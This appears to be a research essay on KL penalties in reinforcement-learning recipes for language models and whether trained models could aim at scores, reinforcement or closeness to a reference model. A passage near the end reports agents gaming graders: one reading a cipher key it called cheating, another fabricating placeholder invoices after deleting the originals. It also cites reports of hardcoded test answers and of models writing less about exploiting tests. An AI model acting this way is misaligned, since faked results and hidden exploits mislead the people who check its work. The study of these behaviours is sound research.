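KL divergence predicted forgetting better in a small network than in language models. A curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96) in a three-layer network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, compared with 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noisier measurements, but they haven't tested the largest models and don't know why divergence on a new task should damage old abilities. In the small network, the best predictor was KL(π_ref‖π), the direction whose gradient you get by using k3 in the loss. The usual direction, KL(π‖π_ref),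 had an R² of 0.93, while measures of how far the network's weights had moved had an R² of at most 0.58.

Two features of reinforcement learning could have kept the models close. They learned from their own answers, and they received negative as well as positive feedback. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by comparing four methods on the science questions:

| Method | Learns from its own answers | Uses negative examples | Divergence |
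|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | yes | yes | small |
| Reinforcing only correct answers | yes | no | small |
| SimPO, a preference-training method | no | yes | large |
| Supervised fine-tuning | no | no | large |

A model stayed close to the original because it learned from its own answers. Supervised fine-tuning could do even better with well-chosen answers. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels closest to the original network's predictions, and a network trained on those labels forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

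They also prove, under idealised conditions, that policy-gradient training with a score of 0 or 1 ends at the perfectly scoring policy closest to the starting one. The earlier example, in which the starting model uses the usual correct method 30% of the time and the rare one 2% of the time, illustrates the result:

| Policy after training | Score | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct methods, in their original ratio of 15 to 1 | 1 | 1.14 nats |
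| Always the usual method | 1 | 1.20 nats |
| Always the rare method | 1 | 3.91 nats |

The policy in the top row, Dymetman's filtered model, is the closest to the starting model. Real training may drift towards the middle row, because the policy samples the usual method more often and so reinforces it more often. Both policies are far closer to the starting model than the one that always uses the rare method. Supervised fine-tuning would produce that policy if the supplied answers all used the rare method. Reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce it, because it samples the rare method only once for every fifteen uses of the usual one.

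So a score-seeker, a reinforcement-seeker and a model with no aim for its training could all end up close to the reference model. Because the objective in these runs contained no penalty, a reinforcement-seeker had nothing to gain from closeness itself. Behaving like the reference model is therefore no evidence that a model values being close to it.

Comparing runs with different values of β doesn't resolve this either. A larger β changes the gradient, and in a model that understands its training, it would also change which answers the model expects to be reinforced. A shift towards the reference model could come from either change. The experiments above measure scores, accuracy, divergence or text, not the trained model's aim. Testing for that aim would require changing the model's beliefs about β while keeping the training fixed.

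## What current training runs include and what models are seen to pursue

A model can learn to care about a KL penalty only if its training includes one, and many recent training recipes no longer include one. OpenAI published the KL coefficient, β, for InstructGPT in 2022, but closed laboratories mostly don't disclose such settings for their current models. Most of the evidence therefore comes from developers who release their models openly.

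### Recipes of 2025 and 2026

Lambert writes in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that developers are dropping the KL penalty from their recipes for training agents, which are models that use tools over many turns. His examples are GLM-5, from Zhipu AI, and the Kimi models, from Moonshot AI, both Chinese companies, and TMax, a set of small command-line agents that he helped build. The developers' own reports support his claim about GLM-5 and TMax, but Kimi K2 is a more complicated case.

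| Recipe | Tasks | KL penalty towards a fixed reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | general | none, but a term for leaving the previous policy |
| GLM-5 (February 2026), reasoning stage | mathematics, science, code | none |
| GUI-Libra (February 2026) | operating graphical interfaces | small penalty, which worked better than none |
| TMax (June 2026) | command-line work | β = 0 |
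| open-instruct (library default) | any | β = 0.05, in the loss |

The last row describes a default, which trainers can override. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) built its training on open-instruct and set β to zero. Lambert also shows an open-instruct run of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β at zero, where the software still recorded the KL divergence. The divergence rose and then fluctuated over about a million episodes. A KL curve in a training log therefore doesn't show that the run had a KL penalty.

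Developers mostly give speed as the reason for removing the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026) describes removing the KL term from IcePop, an existing algorithm, "to accelerate RL improvement". For TMax, Lambert reports that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

He also argues that automatic checkers are much harder to over-optimise than reward models, so the penalty is less necessary. TMax's own data suggest some caution about this. Ivison and colleagues had a language model judge inspect their first 14,601 tasks, and it labelled 76.4% of the checkers too weak to enforce a correct solution. Another 10.9% of the tasks leaked the answer. They had a language model rewrite the faulty checkers and environments, and dropped the tasks it couldn't repair. A nine-billion-parameter model trained on the repaired set scored 65.6% on one benchmark, compared with 59.8% for the same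 model trained on the original tasks. They corrected the faulty reward directly, which is easier with a checker made of code than with a reward model fitted to human judgements.

*GUI-Libra* (2026) trains agents on recorded steps, where the score is harder to fix because success on a single step only partly indicates whether the agent would finish the whole task. Without a KL penalty, the policy's entropy fell sharply. A small penalty kept entropy steady and made scores on recorded steps significantly better at predicting success on live tasks. This is the old argument for the penalty, that it keeps the policy where its score is meaningful, and it seems to hold wherever the score is still a rough proxy.

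Dymetman warns that when β is zero, the objective makes no reference to the base model, which can lead to catastrophic forgetting. Experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the risk is smaller than this warning implies, since their policies stayed fairly close to the starting model without any penalty.

### Limiting drift from the sampler

Developers who drop the KL penalty still limit how far the policy can move, but they measure the movement from a different point. In asynchronous training, the copy of the policy that generates answers (the sampler) may be several updates old. Even with identical parameters, the sampler and the trainer, which updates the model, run different software and compute slightly different probabilities. The trainer then updates the policy on answers to which the current policy assigns different probabilities than the sampler did.

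These differences can ruin a run. GLM-5 has a component that selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, and some fast versions of the selection step could return different results for the same input. With those versions, performance and entropy both fell sharply after a few updates. A slower, deterministic version fixed this. TMax's developers found that runs often collapsed after 300 steps, and computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision greatly reduced the mismatch for one model family. Lambert adds that the instability grew once tasks took more than ten turns and was absent below five.

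Both recipes therefore use a mask, which removes a token from the update if the sampler and the trainer disagree too much about it. GLM-5's rule uses the ratio of the two probabilities and drops the token if the ratio is below 1/2 or above 2. (Its developers write this limit as β = 2, which has nothing to do with a KL coefficient.) TMax's rule uses the difference between the probabilities, with a threshold of 0.1. The two rules can disagree completely:

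| Probability in the sampler | Probability in the trainer | Ratio | Difference | GLM-5's rule | TMax's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 3.0 | 0.002 | drop | keep |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.20 | keep | drop |

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a stricter version. The trainer computes the KL divergence between the sampler's full next-token distribution and its own at each position, and discards the entire answer if the largest value exceeds a threshold. If the full distributions aren't available, the paper recommends using k3 to estimate the average divergence. The flaw in k3's gradient doesn't matter because the trainer compares the estimate with a threshold and never differentiates it.

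A model can drift much further from its reference model than from its sampler. TMax's sampler can be up to four updates behind, and its runs last 500 updates. If each update made some initially rare answer 2% more likely, the final model would be at most about 8% more likely to give that answer than the sampler, but about 20,000 times as likely as a reference model fixed at the start of the run.

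| Compared with | How much likelier the answer is | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The sampler, four updates old | 1.08 times | 0.08 nats |
| The starting model, after 500 updates | about 20,000 times | 9.9 nats |

A gap of 0.08 nats is too small to trigger any mask, so the policy can move any distance in small steps. A mask can set a token's reinforcement to zero, but it can't make a high-scoring answer less likely, which the KL penalty did to answer C in the three-answer example.

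A small gap to the sampler doesn't show that training is going well. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) compares several methods for training on old samples on difficult search tasks. Two methods, ENTR and M2PO, ended with the same divergence from the sampler, about 0.0033. But ENTR had moved the policy much further over the run and reached a reward of 0.337, while none of the other methods got above 0.30.

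These recipes mostly give a reinforcement-seeker the same preferences as a score-seeker. TMax's trainer subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and doesn't rescale the result, so apart from the effect of the mask, the highest-scoring answer in a group gets the most reinforcement.

GLM-5's loss has one further effect, which comes from answer length. It averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers, so an answer's advantage is divided by its length:

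| Answer | Advantage | Length | Multiplier on the answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | +1 | 500 tokens | +0.0020 |
| Long, correct | +1 | 2,000 tokens | +0.0005 |
| Short, wrong | −1 | 500 tokens | −0.0020 |
| Long, wrong | −1 | 2,000 tokens | −0.0005 |

A reinforcement-seeker would prefer a short correct answer to a long one, while a score-seeker wouldn't care which it gave. If the reinforcement-seeker expected to be wrong, it would prefer a long answer. TMax avoids this by weighting all the tokens in a batch equally. Removing the KL penalty doesn't guarantee that reinforcement follows the score, because ordinary choices about averaging over tokens can also make the two differ.

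### References that move

Lambert describes the Kimi recipes, from K2 to K3, as having no KL penalty and no reference policy. K2 does lack a fixed reference model, but the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) gives a loss that contains a log-ratio. For each sampled answer, training minimises

```
[ r − average r − τ × log(π / π_old) ]²
```

where π_old is the policy that wrote the current batch and τ is a positive constant. Differentiating this square shows what it reinforces:

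```
reinforcement = 2τ × [ r − average r − τ × log(π / π_old) ]
```

Apart from the factor 2τ, this is the adjusted reward minus a baseline, with τ replacing β and the previous policy replacing the reference model. At τ = 1, an answer with an advantage of 0.5 keeps gaining probability until its log-probability is about 0.5 nats higher than when the batch began. Then the trainer draws a new batch, the current policy becomes π_old, and the log-ratio resets to zero.

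While an agent is writing, it is π_old, so every possible answer has a log-ratio of zero and the term gives it no reason to prefer one answer to another. But under a penalty with a fixed reference model, an answer may already have a log-ratio of 10 nats when the agent considers writing it.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that losses of this kind are generally biased, in that their minimum isn't the policy that an exact KL penalty towards π_old would give. The cause is the baseline. The loss can reach zero for every answer at once only if the baseline is τ log Z, the quantity that made all adjusted rewards equal in the earlier derivation, and the average score is lower than that. In the three-answer example with τ = 1, the average score is 0.35 and log Z is 0.56:

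| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous policy | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| Optimum with an exact KL penalty | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 |
| Minimum of the squared loss, average-score baseline | 0.451 | 0.385 | 0.164 |

The squared loss is a little more conservative in each round. But the rounds continue, and each starts from where the last one stopped.

Trainers who keep an ordinary KL penalty sometimes get a similar effect by resetting the reference model to the current policy, as Ackermann and colleagues did with their summariser. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) treats the limiting case, in which each round of training reaches its optimum and that optimum becomes the next reference, with the coefficient unchanged. Just as one reset has the same effect as halving β, m rounds at β lead to the same policy as a single round at β/m. For the three answers with β = 1:

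| Rounds completed | Probability of C | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.211 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.517 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.967 | 0.02 | 2.79 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | 2.99 |

By the fifth round, the policy is almost identical to the current reference model, but it no longer produces most of what the original model would have written. A preference for "staying close to the reference model" has no fixed target in such a run, because the reference changes. If the preference is for closeness to the current reference, it restrains the agent within each round but hardly at all over the whole run. If it is for closeness to the original model, the updates stopped measuring that closeness after the first reset.

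### A training stage with no score

GLM-5's developers dropped the KL term from reasoning training, but the last stage of their pipeline consists of almost nothing else. Training on one goal after another had worn away skills from earlier stages, so they finished with what they call on-policy cross-stage distillation. The policy writes one answer to each prompt, and the advantage of each token is

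```
log( π_teacher / π )
```

The teachers are the final checkpoints of earlier stages, and each prompt comes from the training set of the teacher that grades it. This advantage is minus the log-ratio, with the teacher as the reference model. It is what remains of the adjusted reward if β is 1 and every score is zero. If the original reference model in the three-answer example served as the teacher for the drifted policy, and we treat each answer as a single token, the advantages would be:

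| Answer | Reward-model score | Teacher's probability | Policy's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.1 | +1.95 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | +0.22 |
| C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.7 | −2.64 |

The trainer doesn't use the score column. It also doesn't need several answers per prompt, because there are no scores to average, and GLM-5's developers cut the group size from 32 to 1.

This stage has no score for a score-seeker to pursue, and a reinforcement-seeker would aim only to resemble earlier versions of itself. Of these recipes, the stage is the clearest case of training that reinforces closeness. But those earlier versions are mostly products of score-driven training. If the reasoning stage had produced a habit of exploiting checkers, the teacher would have it too, and the last stage would help to restore it. Like the per-token KL losses, this advantage doesn't penalise the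 opening of a response for disagreement with the teacher later on.

### What models write about their scores

Models write about how somebody will score their work. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as hardcoding test-case answers, training on the test set and downplaying problems. It describes this misalignment as still "somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to pursuing good results in training and evaluation for their own sake.

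Ivison and colleagues looked through some of their nine-billion-parameter agent's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and they give two examples with the model's reasoning. In one task, the agent was meant to recover a cipher's key by analysing the cipher's output, but it read the key from the program's internal data. It wrote that its solution "cheats" and that it needed to fix this. Later it noted that the instructions didn't forbid reading the key and submitted the solution.

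In the other task, the agent accidentally deleted a set of invoices it was supposed to extract figures from. It then created placeholder files with the same names and filled in the summary by hand, reasoning that "the task evaluation likely checks the final state". Both attempts scored zero.

The invoice case is better evidence that the agent was interested in the score, because it guessed what the evaluation would examine and acted on the guess. In the cipher case, it reasoned about what the instructions allowed, which a person looking for a loophole might do without thinking about a grader. The developers describe their check as light and report it only for the trained model, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning caused the behaviour.

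Redwood Research also points out that AIs may do worse on work that is hard to check even if they aren't seeking anything. Training gives them little feedback on such work, so they may lack good habits for it or not try very hard.

The passages that Ivison and colleagues quote mention rules, files and evaluation, but not a reference model, token probabilities or entropy. However, the agent's reinforcement learning had a β of zero, so there was no KL penalty for it to mention. Models trained with a penalty would be better to examine, but even if they never mentioned it, that would be weak evidence that they don't take it into account. The penalty discourages any text that the reference model would rarely write, including remarks about the penalty. In UK AISI's coding experiments, models trained with a KL penalty exploited the tests as before but wrote less about doing so. A model that took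 the penalty into account might learn not to write about it for the same reason.

Another, simpler explanation for why graders come up more readily is that tasks often contain hints about how they will be scored. Some of TMax's tasks require an accuracy of at least 0.95, or a program that matches another program's output on random inputs, so an agent can work out what a checker would test. Nothing in the task reveals β. A model might have learned from reinforcement learning papers during pretraining that some recipes use 0.05 and others zero, but it couldn't tell from them which kind of run it was in.

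Length lies somewhere between the two. Kimi K2's developers set a token budget for each type of task, then cut off answers that exceeded it and penalized them. A model can at least roughly judge how long its answer is, so it could learn to aim at this part of its reward without being told. Redwood Research notes that length penalties combined with poor oversight can make brief, low-effort work the best strategy for an AI that seeks good results.

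Developers could also describe the reward function honestly to the model in a trusted part of the prompt, as Redwood Research suggests. Redwood expects that an AI seeking good results would then change its behaviour after little or no further training. If the description also covered β and the reference model, an agent could respond to the penalty without discovering it through training, though it would still have to judge which answers the penalty favoured.

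### Whether a model could perceive the penalty

To make that judgement, a model has to estimate an answer's log-ratio, which depends on two probabilities that the text doesn't contain. The policy computes its own probability for each token as it writes. Only the chosen token goes back in as input, but later steps can also use the internal activations behind those probabilities, so some information about them could survive. The reference model's probabilities are harder to estimate, because the policy has no access to the reference model and would have to infer them from whatever it retains of its earlier behaviour.

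Good knowledge of its own probabilities wouldn't be enough. Suppose that two answers have the same score:

| Answer | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −20 | −25 | +5 |
| Y | −22 | −21 | −1 |

A model that could report its own log-probabilities exactly could tell us that it was more likely to write X, but not that X's penalty is 6β larger than Y's. If the reference model's log-probabilities were instead −15 for X and −27 for Y, the model's own would be unchanged, but Y would carry the larger penalty.

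Researchers can test the two abilities separately because they can read the true probabilities from both models. They could show the trained model pairs of texts and ask which text it is more likely to write, then which its earlier version was more likely to write. The useful pairs are those the two versions rank differently, such as X and Y. The researchers should also ask an unrelated model the same questions. If it does equally well, the trained model may be relying on general knowledge of what language models write rather than special access to itself.

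The precision required depends on what the agent has to decide. Suppose that it misjudges each token's log-ratio by 0.1 nats in a 1,000-token answer:

| Kind of error | Total error | Effect at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Random and independent at each token | about 3 nats | 0.16 points |
| Always in the same direction | 100 nats | 5 points |

An agent with the larger error couldn't estimate the penalty on a whole answer. It might still compare two answers if it misjudged both in the same way, or notice that it had picked up a particular phrase during training. So a test on single words or short answers would provide little evidence about whether a model could weigh the penalty on a long answer.

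A model that passed every such test might know how far it had drifted and not care, so passing would not establish a motive. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because asking a model about its probabilities tests what it can put into words, and a signal it can't report might still influence its choices.

An agent could compute the log-ratio of a draft exactly, without introspection, if it could run programs and had both its own parameters and the original model's. It would need only the few lines of code that trainers use. The original model is sometimes public: TMax's nine-billion-parameter agent is a trained version of Qwen 3.5 9B, which anyone can download.
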